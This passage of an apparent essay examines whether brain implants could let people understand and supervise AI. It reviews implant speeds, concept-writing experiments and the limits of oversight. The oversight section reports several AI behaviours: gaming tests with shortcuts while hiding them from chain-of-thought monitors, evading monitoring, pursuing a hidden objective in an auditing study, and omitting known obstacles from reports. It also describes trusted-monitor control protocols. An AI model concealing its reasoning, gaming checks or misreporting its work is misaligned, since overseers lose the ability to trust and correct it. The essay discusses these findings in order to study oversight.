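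Speech implants are faster. The best evidence is *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (2026), which describes Casey Harrell, a man with ALS. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, up from the 32 that HotHardware reported earlier, and rated 92% of the decoded sentences as at least mostly correct. In formal tests, where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right.

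Harrell produced almost two million words, which is about 580 hours of talking at 56 words a minute, or 15% of the time he used the device. He also used it to control his computer, and presumably spent many hours listening, reading and thinking. Faster speech would make his conversations easier, but it would shorten only a small part of his day.

Neuralink announced a higher speed on 28 October 2026. One participant reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with 5.8% of words wrong, according to iXBT's *«Телепатия»* (2026). The company has not published this result in a journal. If errors occur at random, nearly half of all eleven-word sentences would contain an error (1 − 0.942¹¹ ≈ 0.48). At 99% accuracy, about one in ten would.

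| Task | Best result | People tested | Healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, journal paper | 3.7 bits a second | 3 | 8 to 10 with a mouse, by Neuralink's count |
| Cursor, Neuralink | Just over 10 bits a second | 21 implanted by January 2026 | The same |
| Typing, BrainGate | 22 words a minute, 1.6% wrong | 2 | 51 words a minute |
| Typing, Neuralink | 40 words a minute | Not stated | 51 words a minute |
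| Speech, journal paper | 56 words a minute at home, under 1% wrong in formal tests | 1 | 140 to 160 words a minute |
| Speech, Neuralink | 75 words a minute, 5.8% wrong | 1 | 140 to 160 words a minute |

The fastest speech implant runs at about half the speed of conversation. For Musk's prediction to come true, it would have to become more than twice as fast just to match conversation, and its users would then have to think of sentences faster than anyone can say them.

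### Decoding silent speech

Most of these decoders require the person to try to speak, which is tiring for someone who is paralysed. Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested whether imagined speech would work instead. They recorded from the motor cortex of four people with severe paralysis as they tried to say words or only imagined saying them. Imagined speech produced patterns of activity similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. A real-time decoder got up to 74% of the words right in imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary, which is far less accurate than Harrell's device.

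Kunz and colleagues also found that the decoder could sometimes pick up words that participants had not been asked to imagine, such as numbers they counted silently during another task. To prevent this, they set the decoder to start only when the user imagined a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

In September 2026, Neuralink showed Kenneth Schock, a participant with ALS, imagining the words "I love you" while a computer spoke them in a copy of his old voice. iXBT's *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) notes that the user has to form the words deliberately and that the implant does not read stray thoughts or memories.

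Silent speech might save effort and some time, but decoding thoughts at an earlier stage creates new work. Jiang points out that a word active in the brain may be only one of several the person is considering, and they may reject it. So the user has to confirm the words before the device says them. The more half-formed material the device picks up, the more the user has to confirm, and they do that at their ordinary speed.

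### Would more electrodes help?

Electrode counts vary far more than the results do.

| Device | Electrodes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 16 | In a blood vessel |
| Harrell's implant | 256 | In brain tissue |
| Paradromics | 421 | In brain tissue |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | In brain tissue |
| BISC (Columbia University) | 65,536, recording from up to 1,024 at once | On the brain's surface |

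Researchers have tested BISC, a paper-thin chip, in pigs and monkeys, but nobody knows how fast a person could communicate with it.

Angle explains why a device may need many electrodes even if human thought is slow. A number plate holds only a few characters, but a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read them. In the same way, a device has to record a lot of brain activity to find the few bits that matter. Once it can find them, extra detail adds less. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Noland Arbaugh, the company's first patient, reached 9.51 bits a second when only 15% of his electrodes, or about 150, were working. That speed was already within the range Neuralink gives for a computer mouse.

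*World's fastest brain-computer interface* (2019) describes an experiment in which a decoder extracted 701 bits a minute from people's brain activity through scalp electrodes, but participants could use only 183 of them to control a computer. The task limited them because they chose among 32 targets, one every 1.5 seconds, and each choice could convey at most 5 bits, or 200 a minute. The best participant's signal carried 1,262 bits a minute and still gave only 200 of control. Allowing less time per choice could raise the limit somewhat, but the researchers found that below one second the system became too fast to use realistically.

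Paradromics reports a rate of more than 200 bits a second for its implant, but the same caution applies. This is how much information the device can carry, not how fast anyone has communicated with it.

### What a faster connection could and could not improve

A better connection can remove steps between wanting something and getting it. In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours working with a participant in its speech trial. According to El Español, they added a feature that detects when he starts and stops trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button each time. They also let him call up an AI agent without using his hands or voice. Neither change requires him to think faster. Shorter delays help too, since even a half-second pause makes conversation awkward and a robotic arm hard to steer.

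An implant could also pick up things that people cannot easily put into words. Jiang lists fatigue, shifts of attention, error signals and competition between possible actions. An AI presenting the water contract might detect that the mayor's attention had lapsed at clause 40 and show her that clause again. This could make her a better supervisor, but only if she could trust the AI not to take advantage of her lapses.

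Speed would do much less for her understanding. Suppose the contract has 200 pages of 300 words each. At 240 words a minute, she needs 250 minutes to read it. She then thinks about it for two hours and dictates her objections in ten minutes. An implant that made her output instantaneous would save ten minutes out of 380, or under 3%.

Faster input would not help much either. At one bit per character, the contract contains about 360,000 bits, which the optic nerve could carry in about 0.036 seconds, and this illustrates Bostrom's point about the eye. People can already turn pages faster than they can understand them. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading are close to the limit, since comprehension suffers above about 45 bits per second.

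Improving the report would save far more time than delivering it faster. If the AI could pick out the ten pages that mattered, the mayor would finish reading in about 13 minutes. She would have to trust its selection or have someone check it, but the same is true of anything an implant might send her.

These measurements support one premise of Sutskever's argument for a merge, that faster reports on a screen would not close the gap between people and AI. They are equally strong evidence against an implant that only delivers the reports faster. For his proposal to work, the device would have to leave the mayor's brain as it would be if she had read and understood the contract, without the four hours of reading.

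## Could a concept be written directly into a brain?

Concept transfer means giving a mind an idea by acting on its internal states, without words, pictures or practice. Sutskever's proposal depends on it, and nobody has done it. Researchers have managed parts of it, though, and dividing the job into five steps makes it easier to see which parts are missing:

1. Find the concept in the sender, which could be a person or an AI.
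2. Translate it into the pattern of activity that would represent it in the receiver's brain.
3. Write that pattern into the receiver's brain.
4. Make it last after the device switches off.
5. Check that the receiver passes the working test of understanding.

The first step is furthest along when the sender is an AI, because researchers can record every number inside a model, change some of them and observe the effects. Schut and colleagues found candidate chess concepts by searching AlphaZero's activations, but taught these to grandmasters with ordinary puzzles. Searching a human sender's brain is much harder because an implant records from only a tiny share of it.

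### Does each brain have its own format?

Two computers can exchange a file because both follow the same rules for storing it. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that brains have no such standard. Which neurons represent a concept depends on a person's experiences, genes and chance, and the meaning probably lies in patterns across large, overlapping regions. A simple mapping between the neurons of two brains therefore couldn't transfer thoughts. People solve this problem by breaking their thoughts into words, which both sides interpret by a shared convention. An interface might translate between brains instead, but Bostrom thought building one would probably be as hard as building a human-level AI.

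Even a single brain can change how it represents the same information. *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017) tracked neurons for a month in mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze. The mice's performance stayed steady, but the neurons that carried information about the maze changed over the weeks. The population as a whole was more stable, and its information about the maze held for over a week. A translator built for one person would therefore need regular updates.

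The best reply to Bostrom is that ideas may relate to each other in the same way in different brains, even if those brains use different neurons. Suppose two people draw the same town on squared paper, one with north at the top and the other with north at the bottom left. No building has the same coordinates on both maps, but the distances between buildings match, so a single rotation turns one map into the other.

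Haxby and colleagues found something similar in 2011. They scanned the brains of 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and calculated a rotation for each person that fitted everyone's responses into one shared space of 35 dimensions. They then tried to identify which 18-second stretch of the film a person was watching by comparing that person's brain activity with other people's. They were right about 71% of the time, compared with 32% when they aligned the brains by anatomy alone and less than 1% expected from guessing.

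Shared structure also greatly reduces the scanning needed for each new person. MindEye2, a system that Scotti and colleagues published in 2024, reconstructs photographs from brain scans of people looking at them. It learns from several people's scans, using a separate translation from each brain into a common space. Earlier systems needed up to 40 hours of scanning from each person, while MindEye2 could get good results from about one hour with someone new.

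AI models may share structure too. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that models become more alike as they improve because they are all learning about the same world. They tested whether language models, trained on text, and vision models, trained on images, represented the same items as most similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues did not know whether to call that strong.

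Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further by translating between models without matched examples. Their method learned to convert one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent the meaning of texts, into another's through a representation common to both. It was never given the same text embedded by both models, yet its translations were very similar to the embeddings the second model would have produced itself. This is relevant to concept transfer because an AI and a person have no matched examples of an idea that only the AI has.

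Some evidence suggests that the common structure extends from models to brains. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) recorded from electrodes over a language region in three patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They fitted a map between brain activity and a language model's representations of the words, and the map still worked for words they had left out of the fitting.

These results weaken the claim that brains have no common format, but every one of them concerns things that both sides already know, such as film scenes, photographs and ordinary words. The simplest kind of translator is a table of weights, *W*, which researchers fit to shared items so that

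receiver's pattern ≈ *W* × sender's pattern.

*W* would predict the pattern that a new concept would produce, much as someone can add a missing pub to the second map from its distances to the church, the station and the school. The prediction would fail if the concept differed from the shared items in a way that those items never differ from each other, just as distances on a flat map cannot give the height of a hill. Researchers could test such a translator by scanning students before a course, predicting the patterns that the course's main ideas would produce, and scanning the students again once they had learned those ideas.

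### Why a decoder cannot run backwards

Even a good translator would not give us a way to write concepts into a brain, because reading discards information that writing needs. Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of well over a hundred thousand neurons, and many different patterns give the same average. If two neurons fire ten times between them, each might have fired five times, or one nine times and the other once. A device that writes has to specify how many times each neuron fires, whereas a decoder can work from the total.

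Brain activity that predicts a thought may not cause it. A speedometer needle shows how fast a car is going, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. Similarly, a decoder can identify a concept from activity that merely accompanies it.

The tools for writing are also imprecise. A pulse from an electrode activates many of the neurons around it, along with fibres that are only passing through. Even stimulating a single neuron precisely might not help much. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of research on how groups of neurons work together, reports that neurons in the higher regions of the brain often respond to several things at once. Stimulating one of them could therefore affect several thoughts.

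The hardest problem is that a concept is more than one pattern of neural activity. An engineer who understands why her footbridge sways has one thought when someone suggests a stiffer deck and another when she looks at the chimney across the river. Having the right thought each time depends on the connections between her neurons. A stimulator produces activity, which fades, and changes those connections only indirectly.

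Jiang makes a related argument about skills. Copying a pattern of activity from one pianist to another would not work unless the pattern suited the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual or conceptual knowledge would be easier to write than a skill. It might be, since it depends less on a particular body, though it would still have to fit everything else the person knows.

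### What researchers have written so far

*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first direct link between human brains, which sent a command to move. One person imagined a hand movement while playing a computer game. Scalp electrodes detected the related brain activity, and a magnetic pulse over a second person's motor cortex made that person's hand move.

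*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019; not the Jiang cited elsewhere) connected three people at a time. Two senders watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and scalp electrodes detected which one. The receiver could see the block but not the gap it had to fill. A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex made the receiver see a flash of light for "yes", and a weaker pulse produced no flash for "no". The senders could then see the receiver's choice and send a correction.

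Five groups each played 16 rounds and placed the block correctly in 13 of them on average, compared with eight by guessing. The software also falsified one sender's decisions in ten rounds out of 16, and the receivers learned to rely on the other sender. In technical terms, the reliable sender and the receiver shared about 0.34 bits per decision. With two decisions in each of 16 rounds, that comes to

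0.336 × 32 ≈ 11 bits in a whole session.

BrainNet worked because the players had agreed beforehand that a flash meant "turn the block". The receiver already had the idea of turning a block and needed only to learn whether to do it. The link therefore relied on a shared convention, as Bostrom said communication between brains must, but used flashes instead of words.

Experiments on rats came closer to sending something learned. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes two of them. In one, Pais-Vieira and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a rat doing a task and stimulated the cortex of a second rat, which then made the matching choice. They had first trained the second rat to respond to stimulation, so it too was following a code it had learned. In the other, Deadwyler and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, in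 rats that were good at remembering something over a delay. Playing those signals into rats that had never faced the delay improved their performance. This is evidence that part of a memory code can work in another brain, but the rats that received the signals already knew the rest of the task.

In 2019 Vetere and colleagues gave mice a memory of an event that never happened. They used light to activate the nerve endings that respond to one particular smell, while also stimulating pathways involved in reward or aversion. The mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, which they had never smelled before. The researchers had written one simple association into the brain, made it last and checked it. They didn't have to translate it for each mouse's brain because those nerve endings run to nearly the same spot in every mouse, but no such shared spot is known for a concept like a drought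 clause.

Memory implants for people have so far helped with memories that were already forming. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the hippocampus. They modelled the activity that came before each patient remembered a picture, then stimulated the hippocampus in that pattern while the patient looked at new pictures. Memory improved by about 35%. The stimulation used each patient's own neural code, so it needed no translation, and the patients still had to see the pictures.

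Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to write something more specific. For each of 14 epilepsy patients, they derived a stimulation pattern for a whole category of picture, such as animals or tools. Stimulating with it significantly changed the patient's memory in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, improving it in some cases and impairing it in others. Among patients with poor memory who were stimulated on both sides of the brain, the figure was nearly 40%. "Animal" is a concept, but the patients had known it since childhood, and the device only affected how well they remembered pictures of animals.

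Writing into the brain works best for the senses, whose layout there scientists know well. Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) found that switching on several electrodes over the visual cortex at once did not produce a recognisable letter. When they swept the current from one electrode to the next, like a finger tracing a letter on someone's palm, blind participants could recognise up to 86 shapes a minute. Flesher and colleagues (2021) added artificial touch to a robotic arm that a paralysed man controlled through an implant, and his median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

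Animals can learn a sense that their species lacks. In 2013 Thomson and colleagues fixed an infrared sensor to each rat's head and connected it to the part of the brain that processes signals from the whiskers. The rats took about a month to learn to follow invisible light to a reward. In later work from the same laboratory, rats with four sensors facing different ways learned in about four days, and they could still use their whiskers.

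The infrared experiments suggest a way around the translation problem, which Bostrom also considered. The brain may learn what a consistent signal means, as it does with a cochlear implant. The mayor might learn over several months to feel how risky her AI rated each clause of the water contract. That could be useful, but it would not be concept transfer because it would take practice. The feeling would also tell her only that a clause was risky, so she would still have to find out why.

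### What a brain can learn to produce

Even if a device could write any pattern into a brain, the brain would still have to produce that pattern unaided whenever the idea was needed later. A series of experiments in Pittsburgh tested which patterns monkeys' brains can learn to produce. These experiments are the best evidence so far on how a brain might acquire a new kind of understanding.

In *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014), two rhesus monkeys used implants in the motor cortex to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The implants recorded 85 to 91 signals. If the signals had all varied independently, it would have taken about 90 numbers to describe the activity at any moment, but about ten captured most of the ways the neurons' activity rose and fell together. The neurons behaved like 90 lamps controlled by only ten sliders.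 The sliders can produce many different scenes, but two lamps on the same slider can't be lit separately. The researchers call the set of natural patterns the intrinsic manifold.

They then changed the rule that turned brain activity into cursor movement. Some new rules needed only patterns from the natural set, so a monkey could succeed by using familiar patterns for different directions. Others required combinations of activity that its neurons did not naturally produce. The monkeys had several hundred attempts at each new rule.

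| | Rules inside the natural set | Rules outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions analysed | 42 | 54 |
| Control of the cursor after practice | Mostly recovered | Stayed poor |
| When the old rule returned | Briefly worse, a sign of learning | No worse |

Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the two kinds of rule were equally disruptive at first, were equally far from the original rule and required similar changes from individual neurons. The monkeys barely moved their hands under either kind, and they did not get better at learning new rules as the study went on. The Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a later study, which found that when monkeys learned quickly, they did so by reusing patterns they already had.

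Given more time, monkeys learned a rule outside the natural set in a 2019 experiment led by Emily Oby, which Neuroscience News describes in *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill*. They practised for about a week, with some coaching. Patterns that had been absent at the start appeared in their recordings, and those patterns moved the cursor. Steven Chase, one of the researchers, thinks long practice builds new connections between neurons, which make the new patterns possible.

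Activity in the motor cortex also tends to run through its patterns in a particular order, and that order is rigid, at least for a while. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to run a sequence backwards. The monkeys could see on the screen what they needed to do and would be rewarded for doing it, but they could not do it. In *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity* (Pecchia), Byron Yu, one of the researchers, says that the sequences are obligatory over one to two hours. The experiment did not show whether a week of practice would have loosened them. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) compares the limit to the plateau that people reach after hours of practising a tennis serve.

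People seem to have the same limit. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) describes a study from Yale and the Université de Montréal in which volunteers in a brain scanner steered an avatar with their brain activity. They adapted quickly when a new steering rule used their natural patterns of activity, but made little progress when it required patterns outside that set.

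Computer models may explain why learning is faster within the brain's natural patterns of activity than outside them. According to *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, small changes in connections are enough for learning within these patterns, while learning outside them requires reshaping the patterns available to the network. Another model, in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, suggests that a network can reach the difficult patterns more easily through intermediate steps, which is close to what Engelbart said about how minds learn.

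The natural set may be larger than these experiments imply, because the monkeys were doing a simple task, and that can make brain activity look simple. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, recorded from monkeys doing a more demanding task, matching a changing target by varying how hard they pushed. Activity in the motor cortex varied in many more ways, and far more flexibly, than researchers usually assume. This makes ten dimensions look like a poor estimate of what a brain can do, but it does not explain why the monkeys in Pittsburgh could not produce some patterns within a day.

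Controlling a cursor is very different from understanding a concept. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that recombining familiar ideas might use neural patterns inside the natural set, while creating a new idea might need patterns outside it. Nobody has tested this for abstract thought, which uses different brain regions from cursor control.

If they are right, the easiest ideas to write into a brain would be new combinations of patterns that a person already has, but a good teacher can often convey those in words. An implant would be most valuable for ideas that need new patterns, and the brain would probably have to rebuild some of its connections for those. The monkeys needed about a week to do that when learning to control a cursor, and a device that delivered an idea in a second would not eliminate that delay.

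Stimulation might shorten the practice, however. Jiang accepts that it could guide changes in the brain and speed up learning. It can also force neurons into combinations they would not produce themselves. Researchers could test this by adapting the Pittsburgh experiment, giving one group of monkeys the usual week of practice and stimulating another group with the missing patterns between sessions. If the second group learned the rule in a day and kept the skill with the stimulator off, writing the patterns into the brain would have taught it something new faster than practice alone.

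### Making an idea last without damaging others

A written idea would have to share neurons with everything else the person knows, but it wouldn't necessarily damage that knowledge. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after monkeys learned a new rule for controlling a cursor, their brain activity during the old task changed in a way that suited the new rule, without making them worse at the old one. The researchers compare this to a skier who learns to snowboard and still has a trace of snowboarding in her brain when she returns to skis. Bayones and colleagues describe how brains can limit interference by representing different things along nearly independent directions within the same group of neurons. A device that wrote an idea would have to find a free direction, or it might disturb something the person already knew.

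Mau and colleagues (2020) argue that memories are flexible patterns that experience keeps modifying, over periods from minutes to a lifetime. If a device wrote an idea into someone's brain, the idea would therefore start to change as soon as the person used it. This is good, because people connect an idea with other ideas by using it. But nobody could guarantee what the idea would be like a year later, so an inspector would need to test it more than once.

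### One idea through all five steps

The mathematical idea of a group is a good example because it has a short definition and is useful in many fields. A group is a collection of things with a way of combining any two of them that obeys four rules. One example is the group of four rotations that leave a square looking the same.

| Rule | With the turns of a square | What a learner must already grasp |
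|---|---|---|
| Combining two members gives a member | 90° then 180° is the same as 270° | That people can combine actions as they add numbers |
| Bracketing makes no difference | Three turns in a row give the same result whichever neighbouring pair comes first as a unit | That regrouping is different from changing the order |
| One member changes nothing | The 0° turn | That doing nothing counts as an action |
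| Every member has an opposite | 270° undoes 90° | That a full circle is the same as no turn |

To find the idea in a mathematician's brain, researchers would record her thinking about several groups, such as turns of a square and hours on a clock, and about things that narrowly fail to be groups. For example, the counting numbers from 0 upwards are not a group under addition, because none of them can be added to 3 to get 0. Without these near misses, the decoder might detect only familiar mathematics. An AI would be easier to search, since researchers could show it thousands of cases and alter its activity to test their guess.

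Translation would depend on what the receiver already knew. Someone who understood all the entries in the table's last column would have patterns for them, and a translator could try to place "group" in relation to those patterns. A seven-year-old who thinks of adding only as something people do to numbers would have no pattern for combining two actions. The device would first have to write the ideas on which that concept rests, then the concept itself, and then "group", which is the order in which a school teaches them.

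Writing a concept into a brain would have to involve several areas at once. Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields as they judged advanced mathematical statements. In the mathematicians, the statements activated areas at the front, side and back of both halves of the brain, mostly outside the language areas. The other academics heard the same statements but did not show this response. An electrode array that covers a few square millimetres could write at most a fragment of this pattern.

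For the idea to last, the receiver's brain would have to connect it to the situations where it applies. A mathematician who watches someone shuffle cards may think of group theory unprompted. The device could not prepare the receiver for each such situation separately, because the idea is meant to apply to cases nobody has listed.

The check is the only step that needs no new technology. With the device off, an examiner could ask her which single turn undoes a 90° turn followed by a 180° turn (another 90° turn), and why. He could falsely claim that the counting numbers form a group under addition and see whether she objected. Then he could hand her three cards and ask whether the six ways of rearranging them form a group. They do, although the order of two rearrangements can matter, unlike the order of two turns of the square.

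Ordinary conversation often includes checks of this kind. Dingemanse (2017), in *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency*, argues that people who imagine replacing language with direct links between brains overlook how language lets speakers choose what to share and lets listeners ask what something means, or disagree, before they accept it. Someone who received the idea of a group all at once could not object to a mistake in it until it was already in her head.

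A fair trial would also include a second learner with the same background, who studied with a good teacher for as long as the first learner spent on the whole procedure, including the hours in scanners. For the idea of a group, teaching would almost certainly work better, because a student who knows everything in the last column of the table can learn the definition in an afternoon.

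## Would understanding an AI be enough to control it?

Suppose the interface works, and a device can pass an AI's understanding into a person's brain as Sutskever proposed. Oversight would still need four things:

- a true view of the AI's reasons
- enough time to examine what matters before it takes effect
- good judgement about what those reasons are worth
- the power to act on that judgement

A brain-computer interface would mainly help people see what an AI is doing, and perhaps give them more time to review it. To control the AI, they would also need the power to stop it. A mayor who saw everything, had all week and judged well would still have no control over a water contract that could take effect without her approval.

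### Seeing the real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Supervisors can read it, which is the closest thing they now have to sharing an AI's understanding. But training can change what a model writes without improving its behavior.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, that went wrong in this way. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task properly, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without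 mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted only the mentioned ones would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run, and the percentages may differ for larger models.

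Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, the programs that look for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. This rule can be hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for three incidents in which it accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out.

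Models can also hide their reasoning in other ways. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. This drop in performance is reassuring because it suggests that the model needs to write down its reasoning when the work is difficult, but nobody knows how difficult the work has to be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a central estimate that OpenAI's model can, without writing any reasoning, do tasks that take a person 7.2 hours, but the range runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit.

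A direct link to the AI's internal activity might be more faithful, because the AI uses that activity to reach its decision. But the same accident could happen again if developers penalised the AI whenever the mayor noticed a bad motive through the link. Training would then favour internal activity that produced the same behaviour without alerting her. The link would also need a translator, which might turn an unfamiliar reason into the nearest familiar one.

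The mayor could not detect these faults from how convincing the link felt. Researchers would have to test the link on an AI whose reasons they already knew. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test without implants in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. A trial of the link could have some people use it while others spent the same time with ordinary tools.

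Engineers could also check the reasons behind a decision. Suppose the mayor learns through the link that her AI accepted a long contract because it expected few droughts. The engineers could raise the drought estimate inside a copy of the AI and run the negotiation again. If the copy still accepted the same terms, the estimate was probably not the deciding reason.

That check would work just as well on a written report. The check is part of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Niplav considers interpretability a better investment than brain-computer interfaces. However, collecting the arguments led niplav to raise the estimated value of the interfaces by about half.

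### A thousand agents and one reader

Imagine a thousand AI agents that each write 100 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so together they produce

1,000 × 100 × 0.75 = 75,000 words a second.

A person reading 240 words a minute takes in four words a second, so the agents write 18,750 times as fast as she reads. If an interface let her read ten times as fast with no loss of understanding, the agents would still write 1,875 times as fast as she reads.

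The mayor could not keep up with even a single agent, which would write 75 words a second while she read 40. This is a problem for one of niplav's more hopeful suggestions, that a connected person could follow an AI's thinking in real time and spot undesirable thoughts. Sutskever could reply that shared understanding doesn't have to pass through words. But the mayor would still have to think deliberately about whatever she received, which is slow.

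niplav also argues that AI progress would cancel any fixed gain. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI is twice as large, fast or intelligent. A tenfold gain lasts for log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. That would be about a year if the work of supervision doubled as quickly as METR's time horizons, although those measure the difficulty of tasks and not the amount there is to check.

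This argument is strongest if people have to inspect everything. Managers don't read every email their staff write, and a supervisor of AI agents could likewise rely on samples, summaries and other AIs.

Sampling makes a fixed gain more useful than the gap suggests. Suppose the agents write equally long passages, 1,000 of which contain a harmful step, and the supervisor reads passages at random for as long as the agents work. Her chance of reading at least one harmful passage is

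1 − (1 − 1/18,750)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Reading ten times faster raises that to about 41%, a large improvement if she could recognise the harm. Sampling can therefore catch harm that the AI repeats often. But if only one passage is harmful, reading faster raises her chance of finding it only from about 0.005% to 0.05%, which is poor protection against a single disaster.

A summary of all the agents' work would have to leave out 99.995% of the text for her to keep up with them. Whoever wrote the summary would largely decide what she knew about the work. OpenAI found that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such a model could give a city engineer an accurate list of completed repairs but leave out that the main valve would not close.

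AI helpers are the best reply to niplav, because their number can grow with the number of agents. If every agent had a helper that passed on one passage in 20,000, one ordinary reader could keep up with all the warnings. OpenAI researchers had already warned in *CoT Monitoring* that checking agents by hand was unlikely to scale, and proposed monitoring the models through their written reasoning.

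The supervisor then has to trust the helpers. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues explored one approach in *AI Control* (2023). GPT-3.5, a weaker but more trusted model, looked for deliberate flaws in code from the more capable GPT-4, with a small amount of human checking. This works only while the weaker model is good enough to notice the flaws, which gets harder to ensure as the difference in ability grows.

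Sutskever once hoped that AI would help with alignment. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he and Jan Leike led an OpenAI team in 2023 that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level. They thought people would be unable to supervise much smarter AIs reliably. Leike, now at Anthropic, still hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy. That plan doesn't require a brain implant, but people would have to decide when to trust such a model.

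### Judging what the AI proposes

People who understand a proposal cannot always tell whether it is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals that an AI had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% only when the first researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

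Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a better connection might prevent such misreadings. Others were about whether a technique would work, and two people who understood it equally well could still disagree because nobody had tried it.

AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices in 60% of the 92 comparisons. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance. Those two were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so general ability did not guarantee good judgement on this test.

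The test is small, and each score could be off by about ten percentage points. A reader of *TASTE* also questioned whether the comparison was fair, since the people could discuss and revise their judgements while the models apparently could not. Some of the models' mistakes had simple causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 comparisons.

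Models do better on some other kinds of safety research. Anthropic found that AIs working as researchers were better than 28 experienced people at reducing ten alignment failures in small models. Giving the AIs human ideas to start with did not improve their results. But researchers could measure those failures, so the AIs could find out which methods worked. A supervisor choosing between two plans for a future AI has no such measurement.

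People still seem to make the largest decisions about research. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. In *rTaste*'s own tests, agents proposed small experiments based on a new paper, but were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

Passing on all of an AI's understanding to a person might also pass on its poor judgement, which weakens the case for doing so. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in its newest model during biology exercises, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model overestimated how new its ideas were when they differed only slightly from existing work. A person who shared its sense of what was new might make the same mistake.

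### Do people and AI judge better together?

Advocates of a merge could accept these weaknesses and hope that each partner makes up for the other's. For years chess was their best example, though today's chess programs no longer need human help. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers. Using three ordinary computers, they beat grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill lay in knowing which program to consult and when to look further.

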